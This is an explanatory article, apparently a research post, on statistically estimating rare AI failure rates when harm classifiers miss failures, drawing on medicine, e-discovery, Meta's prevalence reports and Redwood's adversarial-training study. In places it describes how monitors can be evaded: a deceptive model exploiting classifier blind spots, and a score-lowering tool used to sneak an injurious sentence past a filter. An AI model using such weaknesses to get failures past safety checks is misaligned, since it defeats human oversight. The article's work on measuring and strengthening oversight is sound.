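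Tests of the method used toxic comments and unsafe answers from a small language model, Alpaca-7B. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with the best earlier methods, including PPI++. A version that sorts outputs into groups by the classifier's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30 per cent. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

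By default, the limits on r come from the failures in the labelled set. Shen and colleagues start by treating every recall from 0 to 1 as equally likely, update this with the labelled failures, and keep a range that has a 75 per cent probability. With no labelled failures, there is nothing to update, and leaving out equal shares at both ends gives a range for r of 0.125 to 0.875. This would exclude a recall of 0.9 and, more seriously, a recall near zero, which is the dangerous case, without any evidence against either.

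Shen and colleagues also calculate how much unlabelled outputs can contribute. When r and α are unknown, the classifier's verdicts can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a share of

J²p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)],

which is the squared correlation between flags and failures. For p = 10⁻⁶, r = 0.9 and α = 0.001, this is 0.08 per cent. A tester with ten million human labels who adds an unlimited number of classifier verdicts therefore gains about as much precision as from 8,000 more human labels. Chen and colleagues' result that PPI++ is the most precise method still holds, but even the best method gets almost nothing from the classifier here.

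The limit goes away if the tester knows the classifier's recall r and false-positive rate α. Precision then keeps improving with more labeled outputs, although a billion outputs would still give a standard error slightly larger than p. Any mistake in the assumed rates also creates a bias that more data can't remove. Shen and colleagues show that a small mistake in α creates (1 − p)/p times as much bias as an equal mistake in r, or about a million times as much at p = 10⁻⁶. They conclude that accurate bounds on the false-positive rate matter most for modern models, which rarely fail. This is right for small mistakes, but a tester who assumes a recall of 0.9 when it is really 0.01 will underestimate p by a factor of about 100, even if they know α exactly.

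### The assumption behind every correction

All these corrections assume that the classifier has the same error rates on the outputs being judged as on the labelled set. Prediction-powered inference meets this assumption by drawing the labelled set at random from those outputs. The Rogan–Gladen estimator requires only that r and α be the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that when the share of failures differs between the sets, the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains unbiased but prediction-powered inference does not.

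This helps when failures are rare, because a tester can build a calibration set that is half failures, measure r and α on it, and apply them to a model that fails once in a million outputs. But those failures usually don't come from the model being tested, and using prediction-powered inference with their labels doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that when the method uses calibration data from one model to estimate the failure rate of another, it is unbiased only if λ is set to 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

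Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that testers normally use the same classifier and instructions on both sets. Fiedler tested whether that is enough by using r and α from Qwen's answers to correct Gemma's failure rate. On the biology questions, the corrected rate was about 76 per cent, but the true rate was 23.4 per cent. Gemma's true failure rate was 4.8 points lower than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points higher, and the correction put it 33 points higher. The 95 per cent interval for the corrected difference ran from 19 to 49 points, so a tester would have been confident that Qwen was the better model.

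If a tester uses r′ and α′ when the true rates are r and α, the corrected estimate is wrong by

[(1 − p)(α − α′) + p(r − r′)] ÷ (r′ − α′),

even with unlimited data. On the biology questions, the first term was the important one, because the classifier wrongly flagged 25.4 per cent of Gemma's right answers but only 1.2 per cent of Qwen's. With rare failures, a tiny difference is enough. If α is 0.00101 instead of 0.001, the error is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or eleven times a failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

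A tester who reads the flagged outputs no longer needs α, so the first term drops out. The estimate is then p multiplied by r/r′, which is too low whenever recall on the model's real failures is lower than on the calibration set. If r′ is 0.9 and r is 0.009, the estimate is a hundredth of p, and if r is zero, the estimate is zero. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this bias because it covers only sampling error.

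Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and not sharing a correction between models whose J clearly differs. This check would have worked on the biology questions, where the difference in J was far larger than its sampling error. It would have missed the problem on the mathematics questions, because the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction there made Gemma look 8.9 points worse than Qwen (interval 3.0 to 15.6), when Gemma was really 0.3 points better. The check also requires labelled failures from every model. If a model has produced none, its recall and J are undefined and can't be compared with those from the calibration set.

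## Is recall lower for the rarest and worst failures?

A single recall figure can describe one kind of failure well and another not at all. Suppose that a model fails in two ways. It produces a common kind of failure with probability 10⁻³, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of these. It produces a rare kind with probability 10⁻⁷, and the classifier catches none. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, overall recall is

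r = (10⁻³ × 0.95 + 10⁻⁷ × 0) ÷ (10⁻³ + 10⁻⁷) ≈ 0.95.

If the classifier caught 90 per cent of the rare kind instead of none, this figure would rise by less than 0.0001, so a tester can't learn anything about the rare kind from it. Even a random sample of 1,000 of the model's real failures would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a rare one.

The figure becomes misleading once the developer fixes the common failures. In the table, training makes the common kind rarer but doesn't affect the rare kind. There are no false positives, and the developer keeps dividing the flagged probability by the recall of 0.95 measured at the start.

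| Probability of the common kind | True failure probability p | Actual recall | Developer's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0001 × 10⁻³ | 0.95 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.475 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the estimate is within about 1 per cent of the true value. In the fourth, it is a hundredth of the true value, although the same classifier still catches 95 per cent of the common kind.

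The first row is also less reassuring if the rare failures are worse. If each one does 100,000 times as much damage as a common failure, rare failures cause about 91 per cent of the expected damage. The classifier then catches 95 per cent of failures, but the ones it catches cause less than 9 per cent of the damage.

The example assumes that the classifier misses every rare failure, but real classifiers may catch some. Rare failures also aren't always the worst ones. A model might almost never produce a mild insult in Latin but give dangerous medical advice fairly often.

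### Spectrum bias in medicine

In medicine, a test's sensitivity, the term for recall, can differ between groups of patients, for example with the severity or location of the disease. A study that includes too narrow a range of patients can therefore misrepresent how the test would perform in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this problem in 1978, according to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*.

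This became known as spectrum bias. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* calls it the "spectrum effect" instead, because the variation would exist even if every study were well designed. Many diseases range from clearly absent to clearly present, and a test is more likely to make mistakes on the cases in between. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* makes the same point about a stomach infection, and adds that a patient's other conditions can cause false negatives. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a large effect in a meta-analysis of scans for ruptured breast implants, where accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies.

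Severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease, so the medical parallel suggests that recall measured on obvious cases will be too high for less obvious ones. It doesn't suggest that classifiers miss the worst failures most often. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives an example from policing. In a laboratory study, specially trained officers were better at recognising people who had taken a high dose of a drug than people who had taken a lower dose, and this held for every drug tested at different doses. The study's author nevertheless highlighted accuracy at three and six times the usual prescription level. Two other studies included only people already arrested for impaired driving.

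The failures used to test harm classifiers are also preselected, since most are answers to openly harmful requests. Timm and colleagues refined half of their requests until a harmless purpose was unlikely, and had subject-matter experts check them. They also avoided extreme worst-case scenarios to keep the requests realistic. Both choices make sense for testing a model's safeguards, but they exclude ambiguous failures and the most extreme ones, so the measured recall may not apply to either.

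### Too few examples to learn from

Classifiers usually learn from examples, and there are fewest examples of the rarest failures. If developers trained a classifier on a million random outputs from the model in the table's first row, the training set would contain about 1,000 common failures and probably no rare ones. Even with a much larger set, a classifier that missed every rare failure would misclassify only one more output in ten million, so training that rewards average accuracy would do almost nothing to correct those misses.

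The Alignment Research Center describes the same difficulty with sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent a network's activations as combinations of a few recurring features. The autoencoder may never learn a feature for lethality, because that feature might be almost useless for describing ordinary inputs, even if it would be very useful for predicting a catastrophe.

Developers can write or provoke examples of severe failures instead of waiting for them to occur. *BingoGuard* (2025) introduces a moderation classifier of the same name and a test set of 988 responses labelled with four levels of severity. The highest level has 259 responses and the lowest only 128. A classifier built on a general language model can also follow a written description of a harm even if its training data included no labelled examples of it. The scarcity of real examples is therefore a weaker reason to expect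 low recall on harms that developers have thought of, though it remains a strong reason to expect it on harms that no one has thought to describe.

Written descriptions can be incomplete too. Timm and colleagues' classifier counts a response as harmful only if it contains at least half of the harmful details listed for that request. The lists came from answers that a jailbroken version of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave to the same requests. A response that is dangerous in an unusual way is less likely to match such a list than a typical dangerous response is.

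Calibration sets can have similar gaps. Maple and colleagues added two of the twelve attacks in the MLCommons benchmark after finalising the set of responses for human labelling. The set therefore contains no responses to either attack, and the published miss rate provides no direct evidence about them.

### Harm that is hard to recognise from the output

While validating the classifier, Maple and colleagues found a limitation that affected the attack in one of the benchmark's eight jailbreak categories, "content framing and deception". They excluded that attack from all their results. They describe the problem only as an evaluator limitation, so the classifier may have missed harmful responses, flagged harmless ones, or both.

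The published figure, 18.65 per cent of responses flagged under attack, therefore covers eleven of the twelve attacks. If every attack counted equally, including the twelfth could have changed the average to anything from 17.1 to 25.4 per cent. Leaving out an attack that the classifier couldn't judge was sensible, but anyone who uses 18.65 per cent as the average for all types of jailbreak is assuming that the missing type resembles the others.

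The same problem may affect some of the results that Maple and colleagues kept. For three of the five large models, the classifier flagged a smaller share of responses to jailbroken requests than to plain ones. The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused. Or the classifier may have failed to decode harmful answers. Maple and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. If the last one is right, the models looked safer only because the classifier's recall fell.

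Whether an output is harmful sometimes depends on information outside it. The Alignment Research Center notes that it may be hard to tell whether an action is catastrophic without seeing the input that led to it. Developers can give the classifier both the input and the output, but even this may not be enough for an AI agent. A command that deletes a database looks the same whether the database is a test copy or a hospital's only set of patient records. A classifier that reads only the command is no more likely to catch the second case, even though it is far worse.

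### Blind spots that the model and classifier share

Many harm classifiers are language models, so they may have the same gaps in knowledge as the models they check. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

To measure similarity, they had to allow for agreement by chance. If two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions. A standard measure called error consistency is

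k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree in this sense on 91 per cent of questions, k is 0.5. Each model then errs on 55 per cent of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with 10 per cent if their errors were independent. Goel and colleagues' own measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

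In one study, nine language models marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjustment for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 41 per cent.

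*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared mistakes can directly cause misses. In its experiment, the classifier answers each question itself and accepts another model's answer if the two match, so it passes a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

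In this kind of experiment, recall can fall as failures become rarer. Suppose the classifier also gets half of the model's failed questions wrong, and makes the same mistake as the model on 60 per cent of those. It then misses 30 per cent of the failures. If the model improves until it fails only on questions that the classifier also gets wrong, the miss rate rises to 60 per cent. The remaining questions are hard for both the model and the classifier, so the miss rate can rise without any deception by the model.

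Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different companies. The models they tested are several generations old, but newer papers have also found correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found them among language models used as classifiers, including frontier models, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found them between two kinds of classifier.

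These experiments are about correctness, so the results may not carry over to every kind of harm. A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply because of a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues asked the models they tested whether the requests were harmful. For almost every request about chemical weapons or explosives, every model answered that it was. A classifier with the same knowledge could presumably recognise a harmful answer. Shared blind spots are a greater concern for accidents. If neither the model nor the classifier has learned that two medicines are lethal in combination, the model may recommend them and the classifier may classify the answer as harmless.

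The Alignment Research Center's argument for weak classifiers fails for a deceptive model that knows the classifier's weaknesses. Such a model would have reasons both to fail rarely and to fail in ways the classifier misses, so recall would be lower for rare failures. This is an argument rather than a measured effect, and existing benchmarks can't test it well because attackers asked for the failures in them.

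### Why the worst failures might be easier to catch

Extreme harm is often more blatant than milder harm. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent contain specific technical content that rarely appears in harmless answers, whereas a biased remark may differ only slightly from an acceptable one. Timm and colleagues considered this when they chose their requests, and noted that extreme scenarios may be easier for safeguards to identify.

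Developers can also apply stricter rules to the worst harms. In the MLCommons standard, a response about child sexual exploitation isn't exempt for being fictional, and reviewers can't assume benign intent, so a response can count as unsafe in this category even if similar content would be acceptable in another.

A developer can lower the threshold for flagging outputs on a rare subject without adding many false positives overall. Suppose that one harmless output in 10,000 concerns dangerous pathogens, and that the developer accepts a false-positive rate of 10 per cent on those outputs. This adds 10⁻⁵ to the overall false-positive rate, or about 10,000 false positives per billion outputs, which is a day's output in this example. Reviewers could read a sample of the flagged outputs on this subject to estimate how many are real failures.

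The lower threshold helps only if the classifier detects that an output concerns pathogens. It should improve recall on failures that are obviously about a dangerous subject but not obviously harmful, but it would not improve recall on failures that look like routine work on something else.

### Recall by domain and severity

The available measurements don't show whether recall falls or rises with severity. Timm and colleagues' classifier missed a larger share of failures in biology than in any other domain, which is worrying because a biological weapon could kill very many people. But nuclear and chemical weapons could also kill very many people, and the classifier missed a smaller share of failures in those domains than in explosives.

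Sampling error could also account for much of the variation. If recall were the same in all five domains, samples of these sizes would show differences at least this large about 11 per cent of the time, according to a chi-squared test. The ranking also depends on the labels. Before reviewers reread the disputed responses, the miss rates for biology, explosives, and radiological and nuclear failures were almost identical, at about 34 per cent. Rereading lowered the rates for explosives and for radiological and nuclear failures but hardly changed the rate for biology.

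Because the labellers weren't subject-matter experts, they may have failed to recognise some dangerous biology answers. If the classifier also missed such an answer, the miss was counted as a correct pass. Measured recall may therefore be too high in the domains where recognising harm takes the most expertise.

Low recall in one domain could also affect the study's main results. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if the classifier labels it successful on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain, or 54 out of 72. If recall on biology failures is two-thirds, the classifier would label a jailbreak that worked on every biology request as successful on only 48 of them, on average.

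A random search found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in every domain except biology. Better safeguards may explain the exception, but failures that the classifier missed could have contributed. The classifier can detect at least some universal biology jailbreaks, because attacks chosen by an expert produced ten for the older Grok 4.3.

Maple and colleagues report how often the classifier flagged each type of harm, but not its recall for each type. With plain requests, the classifier flagged 3.65 per cent of responses about indiscriminate weapons and 20.31 per cent of those about sexual content. The low rate for weapons could mean that models nearly always refuse such requests, that the classifier misses more of the harmful answers, or both. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's error rates may vary between types of harm. Their human-labelled responses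 come from only 15 requests, too few to measure recall reliably for each of the eleven types.

A test set with severity labels, such as BingoGuard's, allows a more direct comparison. With 259 responses at the highest severity level, a measured recall of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a large change between levels would be detectable. Even if recall clearly rose with severity, that would be weak evidence about severe failures that look harmless, because no one can label a response as severe without recognising the harm in it.

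## How many unflagged outputs would have to be checked?

The most direct way to find out what a classifier misses is to have people label a random sample of the outputs it didn't flag and count the failures. This estimates the false omission rate, which, when flags are rare, is almost equal to u in the bound p ≤ q + u. The method works without any assumption about recall, but it requires a great many labels.

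If the false omission rate is f, a sample of n unflagged outputs contains no failures with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. After such a clean sample, the tester can reject every value of f that would have made it less than 5 per cent likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so the 95 per cent upper limit on f is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised it in 1983.

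| Upper limit on the false omission rate | Labels needed, if none is a failure | Working time at 30 seconds per label |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 250 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 25,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 25 million hours |

Checking the outputs in the second row would take one person about 12 years, and the third row requires more outputs than ChatGPT produces in a day. A long answer or a record of everything an AI agent did would probably take more than half a minute to check.

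The tester will probably need more labels than the table shows, because it assumes that the sample contains no failures. If the true rate is a third of the upper limit the tester hopes to show, the sample will contain one failure on average and has only a 37 per cent chance of containing none. That chance rises to 74 per cent if the true rate is a tenth of the limit. Finding one failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and finding two raises it to 6.3/n.

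### The elusion test

Lawyers already use this method. A party to a lawsuit may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones, and often uses software to set aside those unlikely to be relevant. An elusion test takes a random sample of the documents set aside and finds what share are relevant. This share is a false omission rate, which Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used review program, calls the "error rate of the discard pile".

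According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, elusion tests are supplementing or even replacing older methods, partly because estimating recall from random samples becomes burdensome when relevant documents are very rare. But a low elusion rate doesn't show that recall is high. Suppose that 1,000 of a million documents are relevant and the software finds 500 of them. The elusion rate is then about 0.05 per cent, but it would be only 0.1 per cent if the software had found none. A sample of 3,000 discarded documents would contain 1.5 relevant ones on average in the first case and three in the second, so it could hardly distinguish a recall of one half from zero.

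ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the documents that people have reviewed as well as the discard pile. Dimm points out that calculating recall from an elusion test also requires an estimate of the total number of relevant documents. Reaching the same certainty this way requires reviewing as many documents as measuring recall directly.

A low false omission rate doesn't by itself show high recall, because it can come from either a good classifier or a safe model. This matters to a court, which cares what share of the relevant documents the other side receives. It matters less to a developer who wants to bound a risk, because the developer cares how many failures get through, and a low rate is reassuring whatever its cause.

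### When only an upper limit is possible

Social media companies run much larger checks on what their filters let through. Meta's *Prevalence metric* describes how the owner of Facebook and Instagram samples views of content, has people label what each view showed, and estimates what share showed content that broke its rules. Because the company removes much of the worst content before anyone sees it, this estimate mostly measures what it failed to catch in time.

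The results are precise for fairly common violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that views of nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07 to 0.08 per cent of all views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. For the rarest violations, the samples often contain too few examples for a precise estimate, so Meta can give only an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence. In Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019), that limit was 0.04 per cent of views for each of the policies concerned. By the rule of three, a simple random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would justify such a limit.

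The true rate could have been far lower than the limit of 0.04 per cent. Facebook warned that the limit might move by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without any real change, which could nearly double it or reduce it almost to zero. The limit is also 400 times a failure probability of one in a million.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates, rather than upper limits, for some even rarer events. About 0.01 per cent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05 per cent contained indications of suicidal thoughts. These are signs of user distress rather than model failures, but they are just as hard to count.

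OpenAI warned that when events are this rare, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. Its system has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the conversations. The company compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It didn't publish the system's recall or false-positive rate with the estimates, so outsiders can't correct them for these errors.

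A random sample of 30,000 messages would contain about three of the psychosis or mania messages. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, so people reading the sample could roughly check the estimate without the detection system. Checking for failures would be much harder. If ChatGPT responded badly to one in 100 of these messages, the probability of failure per message would be 10⁻⁶, and a sample of 30,000 would almost certainly contain no bad responses. OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen to be difficult, where bad responses are common enough to count, but it says the error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use.

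### Independent outputs from the right source

The rule of three assumes that the outputs in the sample are independent. Answers to the same prompt, or to slightly reworded versions of it, tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated answers. Kaur recommends a standard correction, which divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A clean sample of 10,000 answers is then worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to about 10⁻³. Kaur describes this as an approximation, and prefers models that include the correlation directly.

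Published results can leave out the information needed for this. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that readers can't work out from the report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of responses that are harmful is the rate that matters in use, because users receive individual responses.

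Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, also calculated whether eight public test suites, of 250 to 2,100 prompts each, are large enough to detect rare harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding none below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight are large enough. At one in 1,000, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight has. The well-known AdvBench suite, with 520 prompts, would find no harmful answers 59 per cent of the time at that rate. At one in 100,000, a suite needs about 300,000 prompts.

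The harm rates in this audit are assumed, not measured, and two of the suites don't test for harmful answers. XSTest measures whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A security company has a commercial interest in how people test AI systems, but the arithmetic is standard and anyone can repeat it.

Even a very large suite would not establish how many failures the classifier misses. Kaur defines the harm rate by whatever scoring rule the suite uses, so if a classifier does the scoring, a result with no flagged answers puts an upper limit only on q, the probability that an answer is flagged. People could label the unflagged answers, but the resulting limit on missed failures would apply only to prompts like those in the suite. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the test prompts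 resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A tester therefore has to sample answers from ordinary use to put an upper limit on the false omission rate there.

### Labellers miss failures too

If the people who check the unflagged outputs recognise only a share h of the failures, they find failures at a rate of hf instead of f. A clean sample then shows only that hf is below 3/n, so the upper limit on the false omission rate becomes

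f ≤ 3/(nh).

If people recognise a fraction h of the failures they check, a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate takes 3 million labels when h = 1, 3.75 million when h = 0.8, and 30 million when h = 0.1. If people can't recognise some kind of failure at all, h is zero for that kind, and no number of labels is enough to limit its rate.

To measure what the classifier misses, the tester therefore has to know the labellers' recall on the failures that got past it. These failures are probably harder to recognise than average, and the tester would need a collection of them to measure that recall.

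More labellers can help. Meta may have two people review a sample, with a third to decide if they disagree. If each recognises 80 per cent of violations and their mistakes are independent, both recognise 64 per cent and they disagree on 32 per cent. The third person gets 80 per cent of those right, which brings the total recognised to about 90 per cent. The improvement is smaller if reviewers tend to miss the same violations, because the third person never sees a violation that the first two both miss.

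Meta's figures give some evidence of how much labellers miss. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose in late 2025 from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to improvements in reviewers' training and workflow. If the true rate had not changed and the new labels were correct, reviewers had previously recorded only about two-thirds of the violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) also attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training. Nudity and violence are presumably easier to recognise than a dangerous step in a laboratory procedure.

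In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence. AI labellers could make samples of millions affordable, but h would then be the recall of another classifier, which might miss the same harmful outputs as the first.

### A filter tested on 100,000 passages

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research used human labels to measure how often failures got past a very cautious filter (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). The researchers had a language model continue stories by one sentence, and counted the sentence as a failure if it described a character being injured. They trained a classifier to flag such sentences. When it flagged one, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times.

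For the main test, two people labelled each of 100,033 passages, and a third decided the 391 on which they disagreed. The labellers found 2,447 failures. Four versions of the classifier missed two or three each, a recall of about 99.9 per cent. Ziegler and colleagues achieved this by setting the threshold so low that a score of about 0.2 per cent counted as injurious, and the classifiers also flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages. The final version left roughly 73,700 passages unflagged, including two failures, which gives a false omission rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

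The rate in actual use differs slightly from the rate in the test set. Some story openings, such as a battle scene, lead mostly to sentences that the classifier flags. In use, the system generates sentences until one passes, so these openings appear as often in the final outputs as in the inputs. In the test set, most of them disappear along with their flagged sentences. To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 new sentences for an opening and measured what share the classifier accepted. If it accepted 5 per cent, they counted the passage 20 times.

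The corrected failure rates for the four versions ranged from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The upper ends of their 95 per cent intervals ranged from 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the true rates could be substantially higher, because the test had probably missed a few failures with large weights. The weights should add up to about 100,000, so a single failure with the maximum weight of 100 would have raised an estimate to about 10⁻³.

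Errors in the labels could matter just as much. If both labellers had overlooked the same 25 injuries, about 1 per cent of the total, and the classifier had passed them too, the final version would have missed 27 failures instead of two. Label errors could also make the number of misses too high. Together, the four versions missed four different passages, and Ziegler and colleagues considered only one of these clearly injurious. In another, a character remarks that someone hadn't looked well the last time they met, which could mean that he had been hurt or drunk.

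More than 200,000 labels were enough to measure a failure rate of a few in 100,000, but not to tell which of the four classifiers was best. Ziegler et al. called random sampling very expensive for this purpose and suggested adapting methods for estimating rare events. Angell et al., Liu et al. and Yang et al. have since developed such methods for language models, but these don't find the failures that a classifier misses. The MLCommons and FAR.AI tests of harm classifiers each used fewer than 1,000 human-labelled responses.

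### Sampling by score

If the failures that a classifier misses tend to score just below its threshold, a tester can label fewer outputs by sampling more heavily from that range. The tester then weights each failure found by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in importance sampling. Meta does something similar for certain violations, by sampling more views from the parts of its platforms where a violation is more likely.

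In the following example, a billion unflagged outputs contain 1,000 failures, so the false omission rate is 10⁻⁶. The tester has 20,000 labels.

| | Outputs | Failures | Labels | Expected failures found | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 900 | 10,000 | 90 | 10 |
| Lower scores | 999,900,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 99,990 |

The tester finds about 90 failures in the first group and estimates that it contains 900, with a standard error of about 90. To find as many failures in a random sample of all the unflagged outputs, the tester would need 90 million labels.

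The estimate for the second group is much worse. Almost every time, the tester finds no failures there and reports a total of about 900, which is 10 per cent too low. About once in 1,000 attempts, the tester finds one failure, counts it as nearly 100,000, and reports a total about 100 times too high. The method is unbiased only because these errors cancel out on average.

Sampling by score also doesn't lower the upper limit. If 10,000 low-scoring outputs are checked and none are failures, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Nearly all the unflagged outputs are in that group, so the limit on the false omission rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, whereas 20,000 random labels with no failures would have given 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The tester could get a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ by assuming that the low-scoring group contains no more failures than the higher-scoring unflagged group.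 But this is an assumption about recall, because it implies that a classifier with a lower threshold would catch at least half of the failures that the current one misses.

If the missed failures have the same distribution of scores as harmless outputs, sampling by score doesn't improve the estimate. The group just below the threshold contains 0.01 per cent of the unflagged outputs, so it would contain 0.01 per cent of the missed failures, or 0.1 on average. A tester who labelled all 100,000 outputs in that group would probably find no failures. Each label has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a failure in any group, and concentrating labels on a small group leaves fewer for the rest.

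A cautious threshold makes it harder to use scores to pick out suspicious passages among the unflagged ones, because the classifier already flags most of the near misses. In the Redwood project, every unflagged passage scored below about 0.2 per cent, so the scores differed little between suspicious passages and innocent ones. Some obvious failures still scored that low. One researcher spent about an hour rewriting a passage with a tool that suggested words to lower its score, and the classifier passed a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly.

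Contractors using the same tool took 26 minutes on average to get an injury past the final classifier, far less than it took to find two missed injuries by labeling 100,033 passages. But Ziegler and colleagues couldn't estimate a failure rate from the contractors' passages, because the contractors had rewritten them and the story model might almost never have produced them.

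## Can planted failures or independent detectors reveal the misses?

A tester who can't find enough of a model's failures can supply some. The tester mixes outputs that people have labelled harmful into the outputs that the classifier checks, and counts how many of them it flags. If it flags all n planted failures, its recall on failures of that kind is, with 95 per cent confidence, at least about

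1 − 3/n.

The rule of three applies here too, but it now limits the share of failures that the classifier misses, instead of the share of outputs that are failures. This takes far fewer samples. If the classifier catches all of 300 planted failures, the tester can claim a recall of at least 99 per cent, whether the model fails once in a thousand outputs or once in a trillion. If it misses three, the tester can still claim a recall of about 97 per cent.

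The limit covers only failures like the planted ones. Suppose that a share w of the model's real failures are of the planted kinds, and that the tester knows nothing about the rest. The lowest recall consistent with the test is then

w(1 − 3/n).

With w = 0.5, this is 0.495 for 300 planted failures and 0.4995 for 3,000. Planting more failures barely raises it and cannot reveal w.

### A certificate for the miss rate

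Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, use known attacks to guarantee a maximum miss rate for a classifier. The classifier is a general language model given written instructions to block, for example, prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions) or responses that disclose private data. They set aside between 140 and 903 labelled attacks per dataset, count how many the classifier misses, and calculate the highest miss rate consistent with that count. They accept a set of instructions only if this limit is below a target of 10, 20 or 30 per cent, and the guarantee holds with 90 per cent confidence.

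Comparing many sets of instructions makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so each set has to meet a stricter standard. With 20 sets and 149 attacks, a set could miss at most five attacks in the test, or 3.4 per cent, to be certified as missing no more than 10 per cent of attacks in general, and none of the sets met that standard.

The certificates were reliable on new examples from the same datasets. When Jawad and colleagues randomly redivided one dataset 50 times, every certified set of instructions met its target on the examples held back for testing. Even a target of 30 per cent would be useful for estimating rare failures, because it guarantees a recall of at least 0.7. That means p is at most q/0.7, or 43 per cent higher than q.

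Estimates based on labelled attacks can be wrong if those attacks differ from the real ones. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model can invalidate a certificate. In their results, a ready-made detector, ProtectAI, missed 55 per cent of attacks in a dataset of direct injections and 88 per cent in a dataset of injections hidden in other text. A tester who planted only direct injections would have estimated its recall at 45 per cent, although its recall on hidden injections was only 12 per cent.

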